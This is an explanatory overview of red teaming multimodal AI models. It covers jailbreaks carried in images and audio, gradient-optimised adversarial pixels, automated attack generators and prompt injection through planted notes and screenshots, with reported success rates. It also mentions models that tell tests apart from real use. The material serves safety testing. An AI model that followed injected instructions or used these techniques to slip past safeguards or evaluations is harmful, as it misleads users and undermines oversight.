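# Red teaming of multimodal AI models, and the testing of third-party and open-source models

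## What red teaming is and how models take in text, images and sound

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. The name comes from military war games, which in the United States set a home "blue" team against an enemy "red" one. Computer security adopted the term for exercises in which skilled attackers try to get into a network, and AI testers borrowed it from there. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traced this history after a workshop on AI testing and found that the meaning had become less clear as the term moved between fields. Success in breaking into a network has a clear definition, but what counts as "breaking" a chatbot depends on what somebody decided it should never do.

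The usual target today is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and to refuse some of them. A red team typically starts from a description of what the model should not produce, then tries different approaches until the model produces some of it. People can do this by hand or use software. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes an automated set-up in which one model writes or reworks the attacks, a second is tested, and a third judges whether an answer broke the rules.

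Most participants at the CSET workshop thought red teaming had to be adversarial, but some practitioners now use the term for almost any safety testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, and that researchers worry some exercises are more for show than for reducing risk. The narrower sense, in which someone really tries to make the system fail, is more useful because it distinguishes red teaming from related practices.

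### Benchmarks, audits and jailbreaks

A benchmark compares models' scores on a fixed set of questions. A red teamer instead adapts each question to the model's last answer, and may be satisfied with a single striking failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen without trying to estimate how often.

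The difference matters because a model can do well on plain questions and badly under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 hazardous requests to eight models, first in plain words and then reworked with known attack techniques. For requests about violent crime, the judge rated 1.56% of the answers to the plain versions as unsafe, and 16.67% of the answers to the reworked ones. The test resembles red teaming, but it is still a benchmark, because its attacks are fixed in advance and nobody adapts them to the model's replies. Developers also turn red teaming into fixed tests on purpose. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI took the prompts its red teamers had written for the image generator DALL-E 3, used a language model to produce many similar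 ones, and kept the result as a repeatable test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. Red-team results can be evidence in an audit. Unlike an audit, red teaming does not require a standard or claim to judge the target against.

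A red team may find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. It may also find faults that appear without any attempt to trick the model. For example, testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that converses in speech, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A clean result applies only to the version tested, under the conditions of that day, with those testers. It may also make the model look safer than it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

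### Why new modalities got a heading of their own

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image or audio, and a multimodal model takes in or produces more than one. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), an overview of methods the company had used, covered "new modalities" under a separate heading from expert testing, automated attacks and open crowdsourced testing. Claude 3, a family of models that could take in photographs, sketches and charts and answer in text, prompted that section. Before the release, an internal team tested for risks from both images and text, and outside testers checked how well the models refused harmful inputs of both kinds.

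OpenAI's paper gives the fuller reason. The company had brought in outside red teamers since DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that human testers are most useful where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody has enough experience to know what a good one would measure. A new modality meets both conditions, so people have to explore the model before anyone can design a benchmark for it. Both documents are developers' accounts of their own work, so they are better evidence of why the companies tested than of how well they did it.

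Anthropic acknowledged that red teaming lacked standards. Two developers might use different techniques to test for the same threat, or use the same technique quite differently, and then nobody could compare the safety of their models. Anthropic asked governments to fund technical standards. Six months later, in December 2024, participants in the CSET workshop still saw no agreed best practices.

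Progress since then has been visible mostly in text. Maple and colleagues sort attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, with explicit rules for placing each one, and publish their judge's rubric. They exclude images from this release because, they say, image attacks need different access assumptions and evaluation protocols. The reason is fair, but the omission means that a tester of a multimodal model in October 2026 cannot use the method without adapting it.

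### How a picture or a sound reaches a language model

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The model computes on the resulting sequence of vectors. So if another program can turn a photograph into vectors of the same length, the model can process them in the same sequence as the text.

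That is roughly how the common design works. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, break it into three parts:

1. An encoder, a network that takes in the raw pixels or sound and puts out vectors that summarise them. Developers often use a ready-made one such as CLIP, whose training has already tied pictures to language.
2. A connector, which converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model expects. In the simplest version it multiplies each image vector v by a learned matrix W, and the language model receives Wv.
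3. The language model, which takes the converted vectors together with those of the typed question and writes an answer.

The model never converts the picture into words, which matters to testers because a filter that searches the typed request for forbidden terms will miss the same terms in a photograph of a handwritten note. The model may well be able to read the note. Liu and colleagues add that each extra encoder is a new place where unsafe content can enter, and experiments are needed to show whether refusals learned on text carry over to it.

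The connector can also be a separate expert model that translates the non-text input into language. For speech, a recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model receives only the transcript. Text safeguards therefore apply to the transcript as they would to typed input, and tone of voice, accent and background noise affect the language model only if they alter the transcript.

A system that processes sound directly passes on the encoder's vectors instead of a transcript, and these can carry much that a transcript leaves out. GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice is consistent with this design, because a system that passed only text from a speech recogniser to a fixed synthetic voice would have had no information about the user's voice to imitate.

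Models also differ in what they produce. Claude 3 could read images but not generate them, so its failures were in text. Most image generators use diffusion. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by vectors derived from the user's description. Some newer systems connect a language model to a separate diffusion model. Others, including Chameleon and Emu3, convert text and images into tokens from a shared vocabulary and process both with a single network. Testing an image generator requires judging pictures, and a harmless-sounding request can still produce one that breaks the rules.

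### One request through a finished product

Members of the public almost always use a model through an application built on it. For example, a museum might offer an app that lets visitors photograph an exhibit and ask about it. The museum might also run a treasure hunt for children and not want the app to reveal the answers.

A visitor photographs a vase and asks how old it is. An input filter, often a small model, checks the photo and the question for prohibited content. The app then adds a system prompt, hidden from the visitor, which instructs the model to act as a guide and keep the treasure hunt secret. The model uses the system prompt, photo and question to write a reply, and an output filter checks the reply before it appears on the screen. Some companies also monitor accounts and act against those that break the rules. All of these are safeguards, and so is the model's training to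 refuse certain requests. When the app declines to answer, the visitor usually cannot tell which safeguard was responsible.

A test may therefore cover the model alone or the whole product, and the results can differ considerably. Ahmad and colleagues describe a range of versions that OpenAI might give red teamers, from an early snapshot with no safeguards to the released product. Testing the early snapshot helps to show the worst the model could do, but not what the public will encounter. Testing the released product shows everything the public encounters, including how rules are enforced against users, but only once users already have it. In DALL-E 3, a language model received each request first and was supposed to refuse or rewrite anything against policy before it reached the image generator, so testing the generator alone would skip that safeguard.

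CSET objected that most exercises test a model in isolation, although many of the harms people worry about arise from its connections to other services. It suggested that a test of safeguards might always include an unguarded version for comparison. That seems right, because without one, a low failure rate could come from a well-behaved model or from a good filter in front of a badly behaved one. Maple and colleagues expect guarded systems to resist attacks better than models without safeguards, but leave this to be shown by future results.

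The same museum app can illustrate the two attacks that come up most often. The first is a jailbreak. Suppose a visitor asks for the treasure-hunt answer and the app refuses. The visitor then asks for a bedtime story in which an old guide whispers the answer to his granddaughter, and the app writes the story with the answer in it. Role-play attacks like this are old but still work. In the MLCommons test, role-play and template attacks had the highest average success rate of any category, 35.7%.

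Suppose a prankster sticks a note beside the vase, telling any AI assistant to say that the café is closed. Another visitor photographs the vase and the note, and the app tells her that the café is closed. This is a prompt injection, meaning instructions that the user did not write, hidden in material the model processes. Here the user is the victim. An output filter also helps little, because saying that a café is closed breaks no content rule. An injection can do more harm when the model can act as well as talk. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites experiments in which simple injections worked even on commercial agents, which browse the web or use other tools on a user's behalf.

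### Access, and how testers count success

A tester's access to a model limits the attacks they can try. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who gets one prompt per attempt and can't see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its hidden instructions.

White-box access means the tester can read and change the model's weights and internal computations. The tester can then calculate how a small change to any part of the input would shift the answer, and use that to guide the search for an attack. A black-box tester has to reword the input and try again.

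Grey-box access covers everything in between. The tester may see the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, train the model further through the developer's interface, or get a version without filters, like OpenAI's early snapshots. CLIP's weights are public, so when a multimodal model uses CLIP as its encoder, a tester may be able to study the encoder's internals even if the language model behind it is closed.

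These levels describe a test, and the same model can be tested at several of them. Maple and colleagues tested all eight models in the MLCommons benchmark as black boxes, even though the models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights (this is not the same as open source). Testers of a third-party model, one that somebody other than its developer is testing, often have only black-box access.

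The standard way to report the outcome is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (attacked responses that the judge counts as forbidden) ÷ (attacked responses that the judge evaluated)

The judge scores each response 1 or 0, and the rate is the average score. The judge may be a person, another model, or a crude program that looks for certain phrases. Across all the models, hazards and attacks that Maple and colleagues report, the rate was 18.65%. The same requests drew unsafe answers 11.08% of the time without any attack, so the attacks accounted for only 7.57 percentage points of that rate.

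Judges also make mistakes, and studies differ in how many tries they allow before counting a success. Even with a perfect judge and a single try, the success rate measures the whole system, not just the model. Chouldechova and colleagues include the hidden instructions and randomness settings in their formal definition of the system under test, because changing either can change the answers.

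## Testing models that read images

An image can make a model fail in three ways, and each tests something different. In the museum app example, the model must keep the treasure-hunt answers secret. One visitor writes "where is the treasure?" on a card and photographs it. This tests text recognition together with safety training, because the model can read the question but may not refuse it as it would if the visitor had typed it. Another visitor photographs the locked cabinet that holds the treasure and types "what's in here?" Neither the photo nor the question looks suspicious alone, so the model has to interpret them together to recognize a request for the secret. A third visitor uses software to adjust the pixels in a photo of a vase until the model reveals the answer, though a person might see no difference between the original photo and the altered one. This tests how robust the encoder,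 which turns pixels into vectors, is to small changes.

Testers need to know which of these happened, because the fixes differ. A filter that looks for forbidden words in pictures can catch the card, but it will miss the cabinet and the vase because they have no words on them.

### Requests written in pictures

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) showed how well the readable-text attack worked on early models. The researchers assembled 500 questions that developers' usage policies forbid and put them to six open-weight models. Typed as plain text, 44.8% of the questions drew forbidden answers. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers put each request in a picture of text and typed only a harmless instruction to complete what the picture showed. People judged the answers by hand, which is rare at this scale. A question counted as a success if any of five tries worked, so single-try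 rates would be lower.

Results varied widely around the average. One version of MiniGPT-4 used Llama 2, a language model with thorough refusal training, and its rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6% when pictures were used. Another version used Vicuna, a less careful language model, and already answered 83.4% of the typed questions, so pictures could not raise its rate much. CogVLM rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting rate is poor evidence of safety because it often failed to understand typed questions that came without an image.

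A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the picture itself matters. For 50 of the questions, Gong and colleagues typed out both the request and the harmless instruction. Three models gave forbidden answers 60%, 30% and 0% of the time. When the request was in a picture instead, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. In two of the models, the internal vectors for typed forbidden questions and typed harmless ones formed separate groups, but those for the picture versions overlapped. The researchers concluded that refusal training had covered typed text but had not carried over to images. That explanation fits those two models but not the third, CogVLM, whose vectors did not separate in any format.

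Closed models have since become much harder to fool this way. Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, reran the original attack on the same 500 questions, again allowing five tries. It succeeded 3.4% of the time on GPT-4o and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 50.4% of the time on the open-weight Llama 3.2 Vision. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) found a similar gap, with attacks of this type succeeding an average of 4–15% of the time on closed models and 30–50% on open ones. The paper attributes the gap to filters that read the text in images. That's plausible, though better training could also explain it.

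The repair looks narrow, though, because the rate rose to 87.5% on GPT-4o and 51.46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Li and colleagues added a conspicuous harmless object to the same pictures. Results also depend on the choice of requests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMS*, ran FigStep on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and got an average harm score of only 1.7 out of 100 on a standard set of requests. They also wrote sets of requests based on published regulations and security guidance. FigStep raised the success rate from 4.6% to 55.4% on one of those sets and made no difference on another. Language can also matter. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, found that turning typed requests into pictures raised the rate on GPT-4.1 mini from 1% to 5% in English but from 2% to 21% in Slovenian.

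A low attack success rate sometimes means that the model isn't capable enough for the attack to work. Li and colleagues tested a method called MML, which disguises the text in a picture so that the model must restore it before reading it. The method succeeded 97.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 0% on LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model. They attributed the 0% rate to LLaVA's inability to restore the picture. A tester who saw only the success rates would have ranked LLaVA as the safer model.

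Models from 2026 still fail often against larger collections of attacks. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes a dataset of ready-made attacks on models that take images and text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced forbidden output in response to 38.36% of the attacks in one set of 1,100 and 52.64% in another set of the same size.

### Harmless parts with a harmful meaning

Failures of joint understanding are harder to isolate. A tester can show that the combination caused the failure by sending the photo with a neutral question, then the question with a neutral photo, and getting acceptable answers both times. Many published attacks would not pass this check, because one half already contains the forbidden request. In FigStep the typed half is harmless, and the picture sent alone succeeded only 4%, 34% and 0% of the time on three models. The attack therefore needs both halves, but the forbidden request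 can be read in the picture alone.

Gong and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which they chose as examples of systems that already scanned pictures for harmful text. They split a picture of text into pieces that were harmless separately, so a scanner that inspected one piece at a time would find nothing harmful.

Another common attack pairs a request with a generated picture of its key phrase. When Chen and colleagues tried it with the standard requests, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both had an average harm score of zero. The picture alone may have been enough to prevent a harmful answer, so this result doesn't show that the models understood the picture and request together. When Li and colleagues tested a similar attack, GPT-4o rated 78.81% of the pictures as unsafe before any model had answered.

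The attacks that TreeTeaming generated are better evidence. Automated judges rated only 9.86% of its pictures and 6.63% of its typed texts as unsafe, so in most cases both halves would have passed if checked separately. The attacks still succeeded 87.6% of the time on GPT-4o. Some of the pictures may have hidden a request that the judges missed, which would make them disguised text rather than innocent images. Even so, checking each half separately is clearly not enough.

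### Altered pixels

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives a harmless example. PaliGemma 2, an open model, receives a photo of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" It answers "stop". The attacker can change the picture but not the question.

The model computes a score for each token that could come next, and answers with the highest-scoring token. The attacker's software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the difference between the scores for "stop" and "go". It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that favours "go", then repeats the calculation on the new picture. The scores changed as follows over twenty rounds. The last column converts the difference into odds by raising e to the power of the difference.

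| Round | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | about 4 to 1 for "stop" |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | about 66 to 1 for "go" |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | about 3,400 to 1 for "go" |

The altered photo still shows a red light, but the model misreads it and answers "go". Refusal training is irrelevant here because no content rule forbids that word. NVIDIA used the same process to make the model answer "eject", which the designer of a traffic system may never have planned for.

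The general form of the attack replaces "go" with any output the attacker wants:

choose x′ to maximise log p(y₁ | x′) + … + log p(yₘ | x′), subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

Here x is the original image, written as a list of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and x′ is the altered image. The targets y₁ to yₘ are the m pieces of text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The term p(yᵢ | x′) is the probability that the model produces yᵢ when it receives the altered image. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is a convenient way to maximise their product. The index j runs through all the colour values, and ε (epsilon) is the most that any one of them may change. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. An ε of 16/255 lets each value change by up to 16, about 6% of the range.

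The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each colour value, how fast the objective would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. The software takes a small step in the direction that improves the objective, pulls back any value that has moved further than ε from its original, and repeats. The method needs white-box access because calculating the gradient exactly means working backwards from the output through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels, using the weights at every stage. A tester without the weights can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different pictures, but Chen and colleagues consider the number of queries impractical. The tester can also prepare the picture on an open model and hope that it works on a closed one.

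### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

A gradient is useful only if the attacker can change the input in small steps. A pixel's red value can go from 120 to 121, but there is no word a small step from "cat" in a chosen direction, so someone attacking through text has to swap whole tokens and test the results.

An image also gives the attacker far more possible inputs to choose from than a short text does. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated the difference for MiniGPT-4, which converts a small image into vectors that take the place of 32 tokens. Without a limit on ε, that image has about 10^362,507 possible versions, while 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations.

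The researchers then compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4. They optimised a single image to make the model more likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences, and showed it to the model alongside 40 harmful instructions. They did the same with a string of text, which took about 12 times as much computation to optimise. For each instruction they sampled ten answers and checked them by hand.

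| Type of request | Ordinary image | Altered image, ε = 16/255 | Altered image, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

Surprisingly, the image made the model more willing to produce disinformation and advice on crime, although none of the 66 sentences contained either. The first column shows that MiniGPT-4 already obeyed up to half of the instructions with an ordinary picture, so its safeguards were incomplete before the attack. Qi and colleagues also tested a better-guarded model, LLaVA with Llama 2, using prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. Images made on the other two models in the study raised it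 only to 17.9% and 20.6%, so having the target's own weights helped a great deal.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* with a narrower goal, making a model produce a particular toxic word or short phrase. Optimised images succeeded every time on all four models tested. Automated text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the language model inside some of those systems. The success criterion was loose because it only checked whether the phrase appeared. In one text test, a model swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

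Carlini and colleagues showed that the failure of text attacks on Vicuna is little evidence that the model is safe from them. Using GPT-2, an older model, they first found by brute force some text inputs that were certain to produce a given output. They then ran the automated attacks on these cases, where a solution was known to exist, and the better attack found one in only 11.1% of them. They conjectured that stronger text attacks would work. Qi and colleagues are similarly cautious about the gap between image and text attacks, because nothing in theory guarantees it and better methods of searching through words could narrow it.

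### How visible the change is, and whether the attack still works

Not every attacker needs a small ε. Carlini and colleagues point out that a user attacking a chatbot has no reason to hide the alteration, so they set no tight limit and measured afterwards how much each image had changed. A third party who plants a picture for somebody else to upload may have to hide the alteration.

*JaiLIP* (2025) describes a method that removes the fixed limit in another way, by adding a penalty to the objective that grows with the average squared difference between the two images. The optimization then balances harm against visibility. On BLIP-2, another open model, the pictures looked about as altered as those with an ε of 16/255 but produced more toxic text than pictures with an ε of 64/255. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), a news article from the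 university where the method originated, reports that the images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. In one case, an altered picture of a stoplight led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. This was a jailbreak because the model gave advice it should have refused, whereas NVIDIA's model only misread the light.

A tester can often tell whether altered pixels or readable text caused a failure by cleaning the picture. Qi and colleagues added noise to their images and used a diffusion model to restore them. In one test the share of toxic answers fell from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, close to the 34.8% that an ordinary image produced. Gong and colleagues found that random noise did not stop FigStep, presumably because the model could still read the words. If a failure disappears after cleaning, a fine pattern in the pixels probably caused it. Cleaning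 is less reliable as a defence, since an attacker who knows about it can optimise the picture to survive it.

The tests in *JaiLIP* used MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, which both date from 2023. *OmniSafeBench-MM* also used MiniGPT-4 for its white-box tests, and one method still succeeded 62.93% of the time under a stricter judge. These experiments show that the problem persists in old models, but they can't show how a leading 2026 model would do against someone who had its weights, because developers of closed models don't release the weights.

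### Programs that look for new attacks

TreeTeaming also automates coming up with the idea for an attack, which a person did in all the attacks above. A language model plans the attacks and arranges its ideas in a tree, with broad approaches (such as posing as an authority) as branches and specific strategies as leaves. A second program turns each strategy into a picture and a text, using eleven tools that can rotate, recolour, combine, generate or edit images. A checker rejects any test that no longer matches the strategy. When the target refuses, another model classifies the reason, and the second program revises the test up to five times.

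The planner must keep deciding whether to improve an old strategy or invent a new one. It improves the most successful strategy that still has revisions left, provided that its success rate is above a threshold:

threshold = the larger of 0.4 × (1 − N/15) and 0.1

N is the number of strategies so far, and 15 is the maximum. After three strategies, the threshold is 32%, so the planner would try something new rather than improve a strategy that works 25% of the time. After nine, the threshold is 16%, so the planner would improve that strategy.

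Li and colleagues ran the system against twelve models and report an average success rate of 89.48%, with a rate of 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tree seems to help, because replacing it with a plain list of strategies lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 87.6% to 71.8%. Skill at making the pictures mattered more than planning. Against one large open model, using a better language model to make the tests raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a better planner.

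ARMS starts with a larger set of known methods. Its agent can use 17 attacks, including fake email threads, diagrams, scrambled pictures and conversations that escalate gradually, and can combine them over as many as thirty turns. It stores the most harmful result for each pairing of risk and method, but early on it often ignores these results so that it doesn't keep repeating its first success. Chen and colleagues report that ARMS succeeded on 93.3% of the standard requests against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 57.7% for X-Teaming, an automated tester that uses only text.

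The 93.3% figure is an average harm score rather than a share of successful attacks, although the paper calls both a success rate. In one comparison, switching the judge from GPT-4o to o3-mini, another OpenAI model, raised the result from 76.9% to 100%. In attacks on GPT-4o, X-Teaming scored 86.5% with text alone and ARMS scored 93.1% with images, so persistence rather than the images probably explains most of the result there. The gap between the two methods was much wider on the Claude models.

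Figures like these are hard to compare across models because the program tailors its attacks to each target. Chen and colleagues therefore made a fixed benchmark from 1,020 of the attacks. They used others to retrain InternVL3-38B, an open model. When they attacked it again, the ARMS score on the standard requests fell from 98.5% to 69.6%, with little loss of general ability, though the program could still get past the model's defenses.

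Both systems treat the target as a black box. They can find new ways to disguise text and new combinations of picture and caption, but they don't calculate gradients through the target. Doing well against them is therefore no evidence that a model can withstand images whose pixels were optimised with gradients.

### Instructions planted in pictures and screenshots

The prankster's note beside the vase was a prompt injection. Gong and colleagues write that an injection differs from FigStep because the text in the picture conflicts with the typed text, whereas in FigStep the two work together. The injection succeeds if the model follows the text in the picture instead of the user.

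Agents that operate computers are especially exposed to this. Such an agent takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and takes another screenshot, so anyone who can put something on the screen can put it into the model's input. NVIDIA gives the example of a banner advertisement in a browser, where the attacker controls only a small part of the screenshot. The advertisement might contain written instructions. A filter can't remove all text from the image, because the agent needs to read buttons and menus.

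The advertisement might also contain an optimised patch, a small area of pixels designed to change the model's output. NVIDIA made one for the traffic light, a white square that imitated a sticker, and found that slight changes in position, lighting or camera noise could defeat it. It would probably fail on a real street. Lighting and camera noise don't affect a screenshot, but the patch's position can still change when the user scrolls or resizes the window. NVIDIA's method also requires the model's weights, so for a closed agent, written instructions are the simpler threat to test first.

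Jailbreak success rates are a poor guide to this risk. FigStep's 3.4% on GPT-4o measures how often the model answered questions it should have refused, but an injected instruction, such as the note about the café, may contain nothing that the model should refuse. A useful test gives the agent a harmless task, plants an instruction on the screen, and checks the agent's actions as well as its words. It should also record whether the agent finished the original task, since an agent that ignored everything on the screen would resist every injection but be useless.

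NVIDIA advises developers to test how the surrounding software handles unexpected output from the model. A controller that accepts only "stop" and "go" can reject "eject", but it can't detect an incorrect "go" without another source of information about the traffic light.

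## Testing models that listen to speech and sound

Suppose the museum app also accepts spoken questions. If a curator and a six-year-old both ask "How do I open that cabinet?", the app should probably give them different answers. A transcript would keep the words but lose the sound of the child's voice, the speaker's accent and mood, and an alarm ringing in the next room. If two people talked at once, it might include only one of them.

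In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models consider who is speaking as well as what is said. They took requests that are harmless as text, such as how to make holes in a wall with a power drill, and had a speech synthesiser read them in a child's voice. A good answer would mention that the speaker sounds like a child and suggest finding an adult. Although the researchers reminded the models that the right answer might depend on the speaker or the surroundings, GPT-4o-Audio answered all 400 requests without taking the child's voice into account. Gemini 3 Pro took it into account 39.5% of the time. When three text models received the same requests with a written note that the speaker was a child, the best of them took this into account 92.5% of the time.

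The models usually heard the cues in a speaker's voice, even when they didn't act on them. When the researchers asked outright whether a speaker was a child or an adult, the leading models were mostly right. They acted on some cues more than others. Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately to slurred speech 76.1% of the time, but to an angry voice only 16.3% of the time. Extra training may help, as *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that it made two open models better at using the age, gender and emotion in a voice.

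A low rate of bad answers can again be misleading. Kimi-Audio, an open model, gave a plain answer to 33.3% of the requests in a child's voice, compared with 59.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it acknowledged the child in only 0.3% of cases, and the rest of its answers were broken, off-topic or too generic to count.

### Filters that read only the transcript

When a system transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, any filter on the transcript depends on the transcript's accuracy, so a tester should concentrate on the speech recogniser. Accents, echoes and overlapping voices may garble the one word that would have triggered the filter, while the language model still infers the meaning from the rest. Because the model receives only text, playing a child's voice to the system will only confirm that it can't respond to how the speaker sounds.

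In a system that processes sound directly, the same filter receives less information than the model. If a visitor plays a recording of somebody forcing a lock and asks "how did they do that?", the filter gets a transcript containing only an innocent question, but the model also receives the sound of the lock being forced. Tests of these systems need to include recordings in which the sound changes the meaning of the words.

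A tester with black-box access may not know which design a product uses. A simple check is to play a recording of a dog barking and ask what animal it is. A system that passes on only words should be unable to tell, although some speech recognisers also label other sounds.

Wang and colleagues found that models refused openly harmful requests about as often in clean speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate rose from 82.5% for typed English requests to 92.1% for clean speech. But testing only refusals would have missed that the model protected secrets much less well in speech. When users asked it to repeat, format or save things like account numbers and software passwords, it leaked them 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% of the time in clean speech.

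### ARENA: a harmless question about a harmful recording

FigStep typed a harmless instruction and put the forbidden request in a picture. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, built a program that searches for similar attacks with sound. For each forbidden goal, it works as follows:

1. A language model called the controller writes a typed question and a description of a recording. It decides whether the recording should be speech or some other sound, such as a collision.
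2. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, reads the typed question alone. If it labels the question unsafe, that attempt ends.
3. A synthesiser makes the recording, and the target model says what it hears.
4. The target receives the recording again, this time with the typed question, and answers.
5. A second judge, MD-Judge, scores the answer and explains what went wrong. The target may have refused, misidentified the sound or merely described it. The controller uses this feedback to revise the attempt, up to 30 times.

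When the search stops, Llama Guard 3 scores the best attempt once. The attempt counts as a fault if the typed question was safe, the target's description matched the intended recording, and the answer was unsafe and drew on the recording's content. The fault detection rate is the share of all 520 goals whose best attempt counted as a fault.

The program never learns the final score, so it can't tailor its attacks to that judge's mistakes. This is a real improvement on letting one judge both guide the search and grade it. He and colleagues compared the results with AJailBench, a fixed set of spoken jailbreaks:

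| Target | ARENA | AJailBench | Average attempts by ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 87.9% | 31.2% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 71.5% | 10.8% | 9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | 68.1% | 25.3% | 12.5 |
| GPT-Audio | 75.4% | 24.6% | 11.4 |

The researchers ran the first three models on their own machines and reached GPT-Audio, a closed model, only through its developer's interface. GPT-Audio was no harder to break than the open models. Attacks the program found on Audio Flamingo 3 worked unchanged on GPT-Audio 50.4% of the time.

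ARENA succeeds more often than AJailBench mostly because it keeps revising its attacks. Without revisions, its success rate on the three open models was 23–30%, close to what AJailBench achieved on two of them. Success also depended partly on which recording happened to be used. Trying sixteen synthesised versions of each sound instead of one raised the rate on Qwen2-Audio from 59% to 96%.

The final judge compares the controller's written description of the sound with the target's, without access to the audio. Suppose the controller requests a break-in and the synthesiser produces a vague rattle. If the target describes the rattle as a break-in, the judge will accept the match, though a person listening might not have recognised the noise. If the synthesiser produces a perfect break-in but the target describes it as crowd noise, the attempt fails. The success rate therefore depends on the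 target's descriptions, and can be calculated without anyone checking the recordings.

ARENA counts a typed question as "safe" if Llama Guard 3 classifies it as safe. The program rejects questions that fail this check during the search, so it's no surprise that 96–100% of the final ones passed. A careful human reader might well have flagged one sample question from the controller's training data, which asks how a lab operator could reproduce a sound "with the chemicals". The recording doesn't have to be harmless on its own either. If it contains speech, the speaker may say the forbidden part aloud. ARENA is therefore good evidence that filtering the typed text isn't enough, but weaker evidence that models fail to connect a harmless question with a harmless recording.

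### Mixed voices and background noise

Real recordings often contain more than one voice or sound. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SACRED-Bench, a test set of 2,481 mixed recordings. Some have a harmful utterance partly covered by a harmless one. Others have violent, criminal or sexual sounds behind an innocent speaker. In the third kind, two people discuss something forbidden, and the user types an innocent question about "the device mentioned in the discussion".

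The table shows the attack success rates for three of the nine existing models they tested, and for the defence they built:

| Model | Overlapping speech | Harmful background sound | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.00% | 99.58% | 53.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.25% | 88.56% | 63.93% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.25% | 93.17% | 84.82% |
| SALMONN-Guard | 12.93% | 5.16% | 14.08% |

These rates measure different things. For overlapping speech and background sounds, the user asks something like whether the recording is suitable for a five-year-old, and the attack succeeds if the model says yes. Success here means the model missed something harmful, not that it helped anyone do harm. For conversations, another model judged whether the answer was useful to someone with the forbidden goal. The judging model also counted misunderstandings as successes. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.93%, 55.12 percentage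 points were harmful answers and 8.81 were misunderstandings.

A model could do well on the yes-or-no questions by calling every recording harmful, so Yang and colleagues included 400 harmless recordings as a control. No model wrongly flagged more than 4.75% of them. The researchers rightly take this as a sign that the models weren't over-cautious, but some weren't cautious at all. Qwen2-Audio answered yes to nearly every question, flagging 1.25% of the harmless recordings and none of the harmful ones.

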